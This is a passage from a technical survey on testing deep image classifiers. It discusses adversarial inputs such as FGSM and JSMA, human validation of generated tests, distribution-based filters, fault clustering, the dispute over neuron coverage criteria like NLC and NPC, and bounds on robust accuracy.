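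These rates are for images built to change class. The FGSM and the JSMA try to push images across the network's boundary instead of the true one, so they should change the true class less often. But the usual limits on perturbation size do not prevent such changes, and a better measure of distance is unlikely to. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as building a perfect classifier, since such a distance would let one classify any image by its nearest labelled neighbour. A tester can reduce the number of wrong labels by lowering $\epsilon$. To eliminate them, according to *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020), the tester must either have people label the images or make only changes that cannot alter the class,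 which is very limiting.

### How often people reject the label

In the survey by Papernot and colleagues, people misread about 10% of the digits altered by the JSMA, roughly twice the rate for unaltered digits. The attack therefore caused only about half of their disagreements with the label copied from the original digit. When the attack changed each chosen pixel by no more than 0.7, people read the altered digits about as well as the originals.

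Later studies with human raters have mostly examined other generators. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, recruited 220 people to judge failing tests from five tools, none of them FGSM or JSMA. The closest to these two are DeepXplore and DLFuzz, which also use gradients to change pixels. DLFuzz adds faint noise, while DeepXplore changes the lighting or covers parts of the image. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the internal variables of an image-generating network. DeepJanus converts a digit to curves and moves their control points.

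Two people each assigned every image a class or said that it showed nothing of the expected kind. Riccio and Tonella called an image valid if both people chose a class, and left out images for which only one did. In the table, the first figure is the share of images that were valid, and the second is the share of those that kept the seed's label. SVHN is a collection of small photographs of house numbers.

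| Generator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | not tested |

The DLFuzz results are encouraging for faint pixel changes on clean digits but much less so for house numbers. Of its 100 failing SVHN tests, the assessors agreed about 73 and recognized a house number in 70. Only 35 of those still matched the label copied from the original image, so the assessors confirmed 35 of the 100 failures. Some of the other 65 may have been hard to read before DLFuzz changed them, since the original photographs often include parts of neighbouring digits. The surveys did not measure how often people misread the originals, because they contained only generated images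 and an easy attention check.

Labels are a bigger problem for generators that make larger changes. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared three types of image-generating network using 364 assessors. At the larger of two step sizes, the three types produced 99, 96 and 87 failing MNIST tests, of which the assessors confirmed 36, 42 and 12. The best type did far better on photographs of pizza, with 63 of 73 confirmed. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two assessors accepted 11 of 25 generated MNIST tests, or 44%. The share rose to 80% when the researchers kept the generator closer to typical images.

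An ImageNet seed's label can be incomplete before any attack, because each photograph has only one official label even if it shows several objects. A network's answer may therefore differ from the label and still be reasonable. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) reports an attack that reduced a network's accuracy from 77.31% to 7.96%, measured against the official labels. When the researchers showed people the attacked photographs, at least four out of five raters accepted the network's answer in 22.01% of cases.

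Some images also have no clear answer. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) lets raters answer "unsure" and reports the share of such images separately. This seems better than forcing a choice, because when people cannot tell what an image shows, a tester has little basis for calling either classification a failure.

### Inputs that would not occur in use

If people can read an attack input and agree with the copied label, the network's answer is wrong, but the picture may be one that no camera or scanner would ever produce. Whether the failure matters is a separate dispute, largely about what "valid" means.

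Riccio and Tonella consider an input valid if a human expert can confidently assign it one of the task's labels. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, instead require a valid input to follow the distribution of the training data. A legible seven on a speckled grey background is valid by the first definition but probably invalid by the second, since the MNIST training digits have black backgrounds.

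Dola and colleagues compare classifiers with ordinary software, where a component usually checks its input and returns an error if the input is invalid. A typical classifier has no error output, so it must assign one of its labels to any input, even an image of static. Its answer to an input outside its intended domain is therefore poor evidence of how well it classifies inputs within that domain, and developers waste time examining such failures. Riccio and Tonella add that pixel perturbations are hard to observe in the real world unless a camera malfunctions or somebody makes them deliberately. They consider pixel-changing generators more relevant to security testing than to functional testing.

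Rare inputs still matter for a network that faces attackers, because the attacker chooses what to send. Attack inputs are also useful when nobody is attacking, because they can reveal faults that affect natural inputs. On the toy network, the FGSM input (0.5, 0.6) exposes a misplaced boundary that also causes errors on every ordinary input in the strip. To show that an attack input reveals such a fault in a real network, a tester would have to find natural inputs that fail for the same reason.

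Experiments with people complicate the common argument that attack inputs should be taken seriously because they show a network relying on features that people do not use. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), participants saw only the perturbation and chose the original picture's class from a list of 20. For BIM perturbations in the one setting tested on people, they were right 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), participants saw images briefly, and most made more errors on images with an adversarial perturbation than on images with a flipped copy of it.

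Some perturbations alter features that people recognize. The network may differ from people mainly in how much weight it gives to faint versions of those features. That is still a defect if the correct answer is what people see when they have time to look, but it weakens the claim that every attack input shows that the network processes images in a fundamentally different way from people.

### Filtering by distribution

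Dola and colleagues built their definition of validity into a filter, an approach known as distribution-aware testing. They trained a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it, on the same data as the classifier. For each test input, the VAE gives a reconstruction probability, which tends to be low for unfamiliar kinds of image. To set the threshold for MNIST, they ran the VAE on digits and on pictures of clothing and chose the value that best separated the two.

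They applied the filter to tests from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, a tool that generates tests by combining runs of the network with constraint solving. On average, the filter classified 42% of the tests as invalid, including all of DeepConcolic's. Invalid tests can inflate coverage. On LeNet-1, the first 100 valid DeepXplore tests activated 69.2% of the neurons, and adding the first 100 invalid ones raised this to 80.8%.

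The filter can also guide the search. Dola and colleagues added the reconstruction probability, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, to the quantity that DeepXplore maximizes, and kept only failing inputs whose reconstruction probability was above the threshold. On MNIST, this produced 5.6 times as many valid tests from the same seeds. Across MNIST and SVHN, the average time per valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7.

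The weakness of this approach is that it can discard many valid inputs. Riccio and Tonella compared the same kind of filter with human judgement. Of 99 DLFuzz digits that people considered valid, the filter rejected 59, although nearly all of the 99 had kept their labels. It did worse on DeepXplore digits, rejecting 65 of the 75 that people accepted and accepting all 18 that people rejected. The filter rejected readable digits mainly because DLFuzz and DeepXplore often leave the background not quite black. The FGSM does this too, so a filter trained on MNIST would probably discard many FGSM digits that people can read easily.

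On ImageNet, by contrast, the filter accepted every image, including Sinvad images that people said showed no real object. The filter also does not check labels. It accepted at least 99% of the SVHN images from both Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, although most of the valid ones no longer matched their seeds' labels.

Testers can therefore reasonably wait to examine a failure that gets a low score from such a filter, at least if nobody is likely to attack the network. But a low score is a poor reason to decide that the failure isn't real, because if people can read the image and agree on its label, the network made a mistake.

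### How many faults 10,000 failures show

Even 10,000 genuine failures may have very few causes. On the toy network, adding a bias of 0.2 to the score for A corrects every failure.

Something similar happens in the logistic regression model that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked. Let $y$ be 1 for a seven and 0 for a three, and let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to seven. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is

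$$\nabla_x J = (p - y)\, w,$$

where $w$ is the weight vector. The factor $p - y$ is positive for every three and negative for every seven. The FGSM uses only the sign, so it adds the same pattern, $\epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(w)$, to every three and subtracts it from every seven. The MNIST test set contains 2,038 threes and sevens, so an error rate of 99% means about 2,000 failures. One pattern and one weight vector account for nearly all of them.

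In a deep network the gradient varies from seed to seed, so the failures may be less closely related. The retraining experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that many still are closely related. In the best case, training an MNIST network on 100 FGSM inputs produced a net gain of about 1,600 correct answers on the full set of 10,000.

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) estimates the number of causes by grouping similar failures into clusters and counting each cluster as one fault. The method describes each misclassified image by 512 features from a separate image-recognition network, the image's true class, and the class predicted by the network under test. It then reduces these data to fewer dimensions, looks for dense groups, and discards images that belong to none.

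The estimates can rank two networks differently from a plain count of failures. A weakly trained LeNet-5 misclassified 9,270 MNIST training and test images, which formed 85 clusters. A ResNet20 misclassified only 3,575 CIFAR-10 images, but these formed 177 clusters. *DeepGD* (2023), a method for choosing which tests to label, measures success by the number of clusters found, on the grounds that a test set can reach a high misclassification rate by repeating the same failure.

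To check whether a cluster corresponds to a cause, the researchers retrained each of two CIFAR-10 networks on its original data plus 85% of the images in one cluster, repeating this for each network's ten largest clusters. On average, the retrained networks correctly classified 67% and 69% of the held-out images from the same cluster, but only 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters. The difference supports the grouping, but the improvement on other clusters suggests that the causes overlap. Some of that improvement may come from retraining itself, which can change how a network classifies borderline images regardless of the data added.

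These were failures on ordinary images, and testers would need to apply the method carefully to attack inputs. A tester who runs the JSMA on MNIST with every possible target gets failures for up to 90 combinations of true and predicted class. Since both classes are part of the description, the clusters would partly reflect the tester's choice of targets. FGSM failures might likewise split according to what the seeds look like, even if the network had one underlying weakness. Retraining would help check the clusters. If training on one cluster corrected most of the others, it would be a mistake to count them as separate faults.

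### The faults that developers report

A cluster groups similar failures, but a developer also needs to know what went wrong. In ordinary software, a developer can usually point to the faulty statement. Aghababaeyan (2024) explains in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability* that even defining a fault is difficult in a neural network, because its decision logic is implicit and failures often come from complex interactions between learned features and inputs.

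Developers do report more specific faults. Riccio and Tonella cite a taxonomy of these faults by Humbatova and colleagues, which includes errors in the training data, mistakes in the code and badly chosen hyperparameters (values, such as the learning rate, that developers set before training). These faults all arise before the network is finished, but the FGSM and the JSMA use only the finished network.

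Some tools also look for the neurons involved in a misclassification. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes one, DeepFault, which compares each neuron's activity on failing and passing tests to score how suspicious it is, then generates inputs that strongly activate the most suspicious neurons. This narrows the search within the network, but a suspicious neuron's weights may be the correct result of training on bad data.

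The toy network's misplaced boundary could have several causes. Annotators may have labelled the training images in the strip as B, or the training set may have contained no images from the strip. The code that loaded the training images may have brightened $x_1$ by 0.2, so the network learned a boundary that was right for the altered images but wrong for real ones. Training may also have stopped too early. In every case the FGSM exposes the same wrong answer. A developer could correct that answer by retraining on attack inputs with the right labels, but if the loading code caused the error, the bug would still be there the next time someone used the code to train a network.

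## Whether raising coverage finds more failures

Testers who measure coverage expect a suite with higher coverage to expose more failures. The experiments with attack inputs support this expectation through an argument in four steps:

1. Attack inputs make the network fail.
2. Adding attack inputs to a test suite raises its coverage.
3. Coverage therefore responds to whatever makes tests reveal failures.
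4. Suites with higher coverage therefore reveal more failures.

Step 1 holds for attack inputs that the network misclassifies but people still read correctly. *DeepGauge* and later evaluations showed that step 2 holds for most criteria, with neuron coverage the main exception. Steps 3 and 4 need a different kind of evidence.

### What the attack experiments leave open

Suppose a tester has 1,000 candidate inputs, 100 of which make the network fail, and 90 of those would raise coverage. Step 2 then holds, but whether coverage helps the tester depends on the other 900 inputs. If 810 of them would also raise coverage, choosing only inputs that raise it gives 90 failures in 900 tests, or 10%, which is no better than choosing at random. If only 90 of the 900 would raise coverage, the tester gets 90 failures in 180 tests, or 50%.

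Let $F$ mean that an input makes the network fail and $R$ that it raises coverage. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an input which raises coverage is a failure:

$$\frac{P(F \mid R)}{P(\text{not } F \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid F)}{P(R \mid \text{not } F)} \cdot \frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not } F)}.$$

An experiment that adds only attack inputs can estimate $P(R \mid F)$, but step 4 also depends on $P(R \mid \text{not } F)$, the chance that a passing input raises coverage. On the toy network, the passing input (0.9, 0.5) raised both NC and KMNC at least as much as either attack input did.

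Coverage could rise for at least three reasons unrelated to failure. First, adding any inputs to a test suite can raise coverage. Second, a perturbation can create an unusual pattern of pixels, which may produce unusual neuron outputs even if the label stays the same. Third, researchers may keep the coverage criteria that respond to attacks and drop those that don't, in which case a rise in the remaining criteria is weak evidence for anything.

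### Suites of equal size

*Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) compares the effect of adding attack inputs with that of adding the same number of ordinary images, a comparison *DeepGauge* lacks. Chen, Yan and colleagues split the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in half and measured KMNC on a ResNet-20. The first half reached 58.53%. Adding 5,000 C&W attack inputs raised this to 63.83%, while adding the other 5,000 test images instead raised it to 64.50%.

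Their main study kept the size of the suite fixed. It covered nine pairings of a network with a dataset, including two steering networks and a speech recognizer. For each attack and each suite size (100, 500 or 1,000), they built 500 suites that mixed ordinary and attack inputs in random proportions. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between a suite's coverage and its share of attack inputs. A value of 1 means that suites with more attack inputs always have higher coverage, and −1 means that they always have lower coverage. These are the results for three criteria on the image classifiers, with suites of 1,000:

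| Network (data) | KMNC, FGSM | KMNC, JSMA | SNAC, FGSM | SNAC, JSMA | Likelihood-based surprise, FGSM | Likelihood-based surprise, JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.16 | −0.18 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | −0.33 | −0.62 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| ResNet-32 (CIFAR-100) | −0.06 | −0.39 | 0.34 | −0.07 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
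| VGG-19 (ImageNet) | 0.01 | −0.11 | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | −0.08 | −0.24 | 0.04 | −0.08 | −0.04 | 0.01 |

KMNC had a correlation of at least 0.4 in only one of the 29 combinations of network and attack, and a negative correlation in 13. SNAC did best of the five neuron criteria, with five correlations above 0.4 and three negative ones. Coverage looks much more useful on LeNet-5 than on the ImageNet networks.

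SNAC also responded more to the FGSM than to the other attacks. On ResNet-20, its correlation was 0.72 for FGSM suites, 0.14 for BIM and C&W suites, and 0.06 for JSMA suites. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the other three attacks, unlike the FGSM, are designed to keep the change to the image small. If so, SNAC mainly measures the size of the perturbation.

Likelihood-based surprise coverage looks much better on LeNet-5, but the result depends on the upper bound, which Chen and colleagues had set at the highest surprise value of any test input. When they lowered it to exclude the most surprising tenth of the inputs, the correlation for FGSM suites fell from 0.91 to 0.08 on LeNet-5 and from 0.71 to −0.86 on ResNet-20. This is probably because most of the excluded inputs were attack inputs, so suites with more attack inputs had fewer inputs left to fill the buckets.

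Chen and colleagues also built suites from ordinary images alone and compared coverage with the share of inputs the network got wrong. None of the 61 correlations reached 0.4, and 45 were not statistically significant. This is a weak test, though, because random suites of the same size have nearly the same failure rate. VGG-19 misclassified about 35% of the ImageNet images, so the failure rate of random 1,000-image suites would typically vary by only about 1.5 percentage points. Even a useful coverage criterion might not detect such small differences.

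The mixed suites have a different weakness, because their correlation could be near zero even if the criterion responded to attacks. If attack inputs and ordinary inputs reach different targets, a suite with half of each may cover more than a suite of either kind alone. Coverage would rise and then fall as the share of attack inputs grew. This might explain some of the values near zero, but step 4 would still fail, because a tester who maximized coverage would stop adding failing inputs once they made up half the suite.

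Zenan Li and colleagues had raised similar doubts in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019). They compared equal-sized sets of natural images on which the network had different error rates. The criteria could not reliably distinguish these sets, according to *NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022).

### Raising coverage on purpose

These studies measured the coverage of suites that nobody had built to achieve high coverage. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, instead changed two attacks, PGD and C&W, so that they also raised neuron coverage. To the quantity that the C&W attack minimizes, for example, they added the term

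$$\lambda \sum_{l} D\big(\mathrm{out}_l(x + \delta),\, U\big),$$

where $\mathrm{out}_l$ is the set of neuron outputs in layer $l$, $U$ is a uniform distribution, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The term is zero when every neuron in the layer is equally active and grows as the activity concentrates in a few neurons. Minimizing it should therefore switch on neurons that were inactive. The weight $\lambda$ ranged from 0 to 100,000.

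They generated 2,095 suites of 100 images each for eight networks, which classified digits or small photographs or steered a car. The extra term worked as intended, and raised neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.2 by an average of 17.2% of its original value. They then correlated neuron coverage with three properties of the suites:

- **Failures found**, measured by the attack's success rate. Of 64 correlations, two were strongly positive (0.7 or more) and 33 were negative.
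- **Naturalness**, measured by two scores that researchers use to judge computer-generated images. One correlation of 64 favoured neuron coverage strongly, and 44 went against it.
- **Evenness of the predicted labels**, which is highest when the network's answers are spread equally over the classes. Three correlations were strongly positive and 21 were negative.

Both strong positive correlations with failures came from one digit classifier under C&W. For that network, the correlation was −0.67 with a threshold of 0, 0.76 with 0.2, 0.75 with 0.5 and 0.04 with 0.75. A researcher who tried only one threshold could therefore have reported a strong positive correlation, a moderate negative one, or almost none.

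The negative correlations do not necessarily mean that activating more neurons makes a test worse. The attack has to cause a failure and raise coverage with one small perturbation, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves less of that perturbation for causing a failure. The average success rate was 65% with $\lambda = 0$, 53% with $\lambda = 1$ and 35% with $\lambda = 100{,}000$. Pei and colleagues found the same trade-off in DeepXplore, where the coverage term reduced the number of disagreements between networks. Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that they found a lack of correlation and do not call neuron coverage useless. They warn against making it the goal of test generation, and the trade-off is a good reason for that warning.

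### Coverage-guided search against gradient attacks

A tester with a limited budget may also want to know whether a coverage-guided tool finds more failures than an attack that ignores coverage. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared PGD, which is such an attack, with DeepHunter, a tool that mutates images and uses coverage to guide the search. The mutations include changes in brightness and contrast, blurring, shifting and rotation.

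Each method generated 1,000 images for each of eight networks. On seven of the networks, at least 99.8% of PGD's images made the network fail, while DeepHunter's rate ranged from 61.7% to 94.4% across all eight. DeepHunter did better only on the eighth, a VGG-16 for CIFAR-10, where its rate was 94.4% and PGD's was 88.7%. DeepHunter also changed individual pixels 3 to 100 times as much as PGD did. The pixel comparison is a little unfair, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge, because rotating an image changes many pixels considerably without changing what it shows.

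The result is useful for choosing a tool, but it does not isolate the effect of coverage, because PGD follows the gradient of the loss directly towards failures and DeepHunter does not use this gradient. Running DeepHunter with and without its coverage feedback, with the same mutations, would show what coverage contributes.

Yan and colleagues ran a second experiment that bears more directly on the four-step argument. They limited how much the gradient attack could change coverage while it searched for a failure, and it still succeeded almost 100% of the time on every network. Inputs can therefore fail without raising coverage, and a tool that keeps only inputs that raise it would discard many failures. They also found that the number of top-k patterns grew almost equally fast whether they added attack inputs or the seeds those inputs came from, so this criterion does little more than count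 the tests.

Yan and colleagues also mention Zenan Li and colleagues' explanation for the earlier, more favourable results. Coverage-guided tools seemed good at finding failures because they included a search for adversarial inputs, but their success was attributed to high coverage. In DeepXplore, for example, two of the three parts of the objective push the networks towards disagreement.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the study with four datasets and nine networks. They added a dataset of satellite photographs, a larger network, and FGSM, a gradient method that takes less computation. The gradient methods again found more failures than the coverage-guided ones. They also divided DeepHunter's tests into those that had raised coverage and those that had not, and found no significant difference between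 retraining with one group and retraining with the other.

Yan and colleagues contrast their findings with ordinary software, where they consider the link between coverage and quality well established. Harel-Canada and colleagues disagree, citing a study by Inozemtseva and Holmes that found code coverage a poor guide to how many defects a test suite detects. So the analogy with code coverage, which gave the neural criteria much of their appeal, may not support step 4 even if it holds.

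### The dispute over NLC

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues tried to separate the effect of failure from the effect of perturbation. They had drawn up eight requirements for a coverage criterion, among them that it should describe neurons' continuous outputs precisely, account for correlations between neurons, and need no settings chosen by the tester. Their own criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), uses the covariance between every pair of neurons in a layer, which measures how far their outputs vary together. For a network whose layer $l$ has $m_l$ neurons,

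$$\mathrm{NLC} = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m_l} \sum_{j=1}^{m_l} |\mathrm{cov}(n_i, n_j)|.$$

The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, so NLC is high when the neurons' outputs vary widely over the suite.

To compare criteria, Yuan and colleagues decided in advance how a good one should rank certain test suites. Two suites consisted of PGD and C&W inputs that made the network fail, and these should have higher coverage than the ordinary test set. Many existing criteria passed this check, as expected from *DeepGauge*. The third suite, a new control, consisted of 1,000 of the 10,000 test images with PGD or C&W perturbations that did not change the network's predictions. It should have lower coverage than the ordinary test set because it was a tenth of the size and caused no new failures.

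Only NLC ranked the suites as required. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the other criteria respond to the unusual patterns that a perturbation creates, whether or not the network fails. This is strong evidence against step 3 for those criteria. Similarly, Ren and colleagues later found that, on language models, failing inputs added hardly more coverage than merely noisy ones.

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, the 2026 review, disputes both the criterion and the test. Two of the reviewers, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, co-invented surprise coverage, a rival of NLC. The review's first objection, described earlier, is that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests and that it has no maximum.

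In the toy network, adding an input that exposes a failure can lower NLC. The starting suite has an NLC of 0.018. Adding the FGSM input lowers it to 0.013 and adding the JSMA input lowers it to 0.014, although both make the network fail. Adding the ordinary input (0.9, 0.5), which passes, raises it to 0.032. The attack inputs lower NLC because they lie near the decision boundary, where the hidden neurons' outputs are small, so they reduce the average spread.

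Discarding the tests that lower NLC, as Yuan and colleagues proposed, would ignore both failures on the toy network. The reviewers applied this rule to the same tests in 20 random orders to see how much the order affected NLC. The lowest NLC was up to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and up to 10.42% below on ImageNet.

The reviewers also doubt that NLC captures what it was designed to capture. In their experiments, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total. Adding up absolute covariances also discards their structure. The reviewers compare two layers of three neurons, each with a variance of 4. In the first layer, the middle neuron has a covariance of 1 with each of the other two, which are uncorrelated with each other. In the second, the middle neuron is uncorrelated with the other two, which have a covariance of 2 with each other. Each covariance appears twice in a layer's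 covariance matrix, so the entries of both matrices add up to 16 and the layers get the same score. The reviewers suggest using the determinant instead, which is 56 for the first layer and 48 for the second, but they concede that this would not solve the problems with order and the missing maximum.

They object to the test, arguing that coverage is not the same as the ability to find failures, so there is no reason to expect a suite of adversarial examples to have higher coverage than a broad set of ordinary images. In ordinary software, a single test that triggers a bug usually covers much less code than a large suite that triggers none. They also defend the perturbed inputs whose predictions don't change, on the grounds that the perturbation moves them closer to the decision boundary, where a later version of the network is more likely to go wrong.

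To support this, the reviewers used mutation testing, in which the tester deliberately introduces faults and counts how many the test suite detects. DeepCrime produced 101 faulty versions (mutants) of a CIFAR-10 network by imitating common developer mistakes. The ordinary test set detected 44 of the mutants, and the perturbed inputs detected 46.

A gap of two mutants is too small to show that the perturbed inputs are better. Both suites were run on the same mutants, so only mutants that one suite killed and the other missed can distinguish them. The evidence is strongest if the perturbed inputs killed all 44 mutants that the test set killed, plus two more. Even then, if each suite were equally likely to be the one that killed a mutant on which they differ, a split at least this uneven would occur half the time. If the suites differed on more mutants but the gap were still two, the evidence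 would be weaker.

A tie would be enough, however, because the reviewers need only a counterexample. The result suggests that such inputs have some value. It is less clear whether the result refutes the ranking Yuan and colleagues proposed, because the reviewers appear to have perturbed the whole test set instead of 1,000 images. Yuan and colleagues justified their ranking partly by the difference in size, which the mutation experiment seems to remove.

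The two sides also mean different things by a revealing test. Yuan and colleagues chose the perturbed inputs because they reveal no new failures in the network under test. Those inputs may still help a tester who wants to detect whether a retrained or badly built version behaves differently.

Neither position supports using attack inputs as evidence for coverage criteria. Yuan and colleagues accept that a good criterion should respond to failures, but found that most criteria respond to perturbation. The reviewers reject the idea that coverage should track failures. They recommend judging criteria by how they respond to test suites that detect different numbers of real or seeded faults, or by whether a generator guided by them produces useful tests. They do not object to the part of the 2023 study that used NLC to guide input mutation.

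### Whether coverage brings variety

Defenders of coverage can answer that the variety of failures matters more than their number. An attack can produce thousands of failures with one cause, as the FGSM does on logistic regression, and a tester gains little from the repeats. Coverage might find fewer failures but more kinds of them, by steering the search towards behaviour that the suite has not yet exercised. Pei and colleagues claimed in 2017 that neuron coverage makes generated inputs more diverse.

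Xie and colleagues similarly say that testing should exercise the network's varied decision logic. They accept that the older criteria do this badly, because nobody knows whether activating another neuron corresponds to a new way of reaching a decision. Two of the researchers, Lei Ma and Felix Juefei-Xu, had helped devise some of those criteria in *DeepGauge*.

Their alternative, neuron path coverage (NPC), identifies the neurons responsible for each decision. It divides the predicted class's score among the neurons of the previous layer according to their contributions, then repeats this layer by layer back to the input. The neurons with the largest shares in each layer form the input's critical path. NPC groups the paths of each class's training inputs into a few clusters. It then measures how widely the tests' paths, or the neuron outputs along them, differ from those clusters.

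The critical paths seem to matter to the network's decisions. On a VGG-16 for CIFAR-10, they contained an average of 13.3% of the neurons in each layer. Setting those neurons to zero changed the predicted label of every training image, while setting all the others to zero changed only 1.5% of the labels. No comparable experiment supports the idea that a neuron whose activation exceeds an arbitrary threshold represents a distinct piece of logic.

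Xie and colleagues report that NPC can distinguish suites of the same size that contain different numbers of natural errors. This is a much better test than adding attack inputs to a suite. They also report that NPC is higher when the predicted labels are more evenly spread. The second result is less impressive because NPC builds separate clusters for each class, so a suite that produces only a few of the possible labels cannot reach the other classes' clusters.

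The best evidence that coverage goes with variety comes from *Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2020), which compares six generators. Five of them choose ten neurons at a time and change the image to increase those neurons' outputs, and they differ mainly in how they choose the neurons. DeepXplore's method picks neurons that no test has activated, while one version of DLFuzz picks those that tests activate most often. Another version of DLFuzz alternates between strategies. The paper's own tool, Adapt, learns during the run which kinds of neuron lead to new coverage. The sixth generator, TensorFuzz, mutates images without using gradients.

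Each generator had an hour for each of ten ImageNet photographs. Besides failures, Lee and colleagues counted the distinct wrong labels found for each photograph and added up these counts. The results for VGG-19, with neuron coverage as the goal, were:

| Generator | Failing inputs per photograph | Distinct wrong labels in total | Photographs with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt | 5,301 | 265 | 10 of 10 |
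| DLFuzz, alternating | 2,131 | 100 | 9 of 10 |
| Random choice of neurons | 1,135 | 56 | 6 of 10 |
| DeepXplore's choice | 695 | 25 | 5 of 10 |
| DLFuzz, most active neurons | 4,713 | 9 | 8 of 10 |
| TensorFuzz | 0 | 0 | 0 of 10 |

The generators ranked in the same order by neuron coverage as by number of distinct wrong labels. The version of DLFuzz that picks the most active neurons came second in failing inputs but next to last in both coverage and labels, because it kept choosing the same neurons and produced thousands of similar images. A tester who counted only failures would have thought it nearly as good as Adapt, but the coverage figures would have revealed the repetition.

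This comparison supports the defence, but it is between whole generators, so it does not show that coverage caused the variety. A generator that searches in many directions will probably find more labels and activate more neurons, even if it ignores coverage. Choosing neurons at random found more than twice as many wrong labels as choosing neurons that no test had activated, which counts against the view that reaching uncovered neurons is what matters.

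Harel-Canada and colleagues also found that raising neuron coverage often made the predicted labels less evenly spread across classes, the opposite of what the defence implies. They explain that some classes activate more neurons than others, so raising coverage pushes images towards those classes. The two studies may differ because of how they raised coverage. Adapt keeps changing which neurons it targets, while the extra term in the modified attacks pulls every image towards the same even pattern of activity.

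Gradient attacks can also find varied failures. PGD can start from many random points, and the JSMA lets the tester choose the wrong label. On MNIST, Lee and colleagues used 20 seeds, each with nine possible wrong labels, which makes 180 seed-label pairs. With neuron coverage as its goal and ten minutes per seed, Adapt found 109 of these pairs on LeNet-5 and 73 on LeNet-4. At the success rates measured by Combey and colleagues and by Papernot and colleagues, trying every target with the JSMA would find between 157 and 175, probably within a few minutes. The comparison is rough, because the JSMA may turn more than a hundred pixels white, while Lee and colleagues kept their images close to the seeds. Still, a tester who wants many different wrong labels will probably do better by targeting each one directly than by raising coverage.

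However, a single fault can produce several different wrong labels. The toy network's misplaced boundary would do so if the strip beside it bordered several classes, and changing one bias would still correct them all. Yang and colleagues found that retraining on gradient attacks did not correct the failures that DeepHunter had found, which is some indirect evidence that coverage-guided tools find faults that gradient attacks miss. The result held when they restricted DeepHunter to simple pixel changes, so its rotations and blurring cannot be the whole explanation. It is still unclear whether the coverage feedback is responsible or only the way DeepHunter changes pixels.

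## What the tests say about robustness

A network is robust at a seed input if no allowed perturbation produces a valid adversarial example, but an attack tries only a few perturbations. If one of them produces such an example, this proves that the network is not robust at that seed. If none does, either no adversarial example exists or the attack missed one.

### Upper and lower bounds

Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. The network's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every such change. To measure accuracy under attack, a tester runs one attack on every test image and counts the images that the network still gets right. The count includes images where the attack missed an adversarial example, so it can overstate robust accuracy but cannot understate it, provided the copied labels are right. Formal verification supplies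 a bound from the other side. It tries to prove that no allowed change can alter the label, and certified accuracy is the share of test images that have such a proof. Therefore

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

A stronger attack lowers the upper bound on a network's robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network to resist PGD and then attacked it with $\epsilon = 0.3$. Its accuracy was 95.6% under the FGSM, 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps, and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points. Each figure is an upper bound, so the network's robust accuracy is at most 89.3%. The tests give no lower bound, and a better attack might reduce the 89.3% figure further.

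An upper bound from a weak attack can be very loose. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.7$, tested only with the FGSM. Changing each pixel by at most 0.5 is enough to turn every image the same uniform grey. The network must give these identical images the same label, so with ten equally common classes it would be right on at most 10% of them.

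### Different attacks, different sets of changes

A network can resist the FGSM's small changes to every pixel but not the JSMA's large changes to a few, or the reverse.

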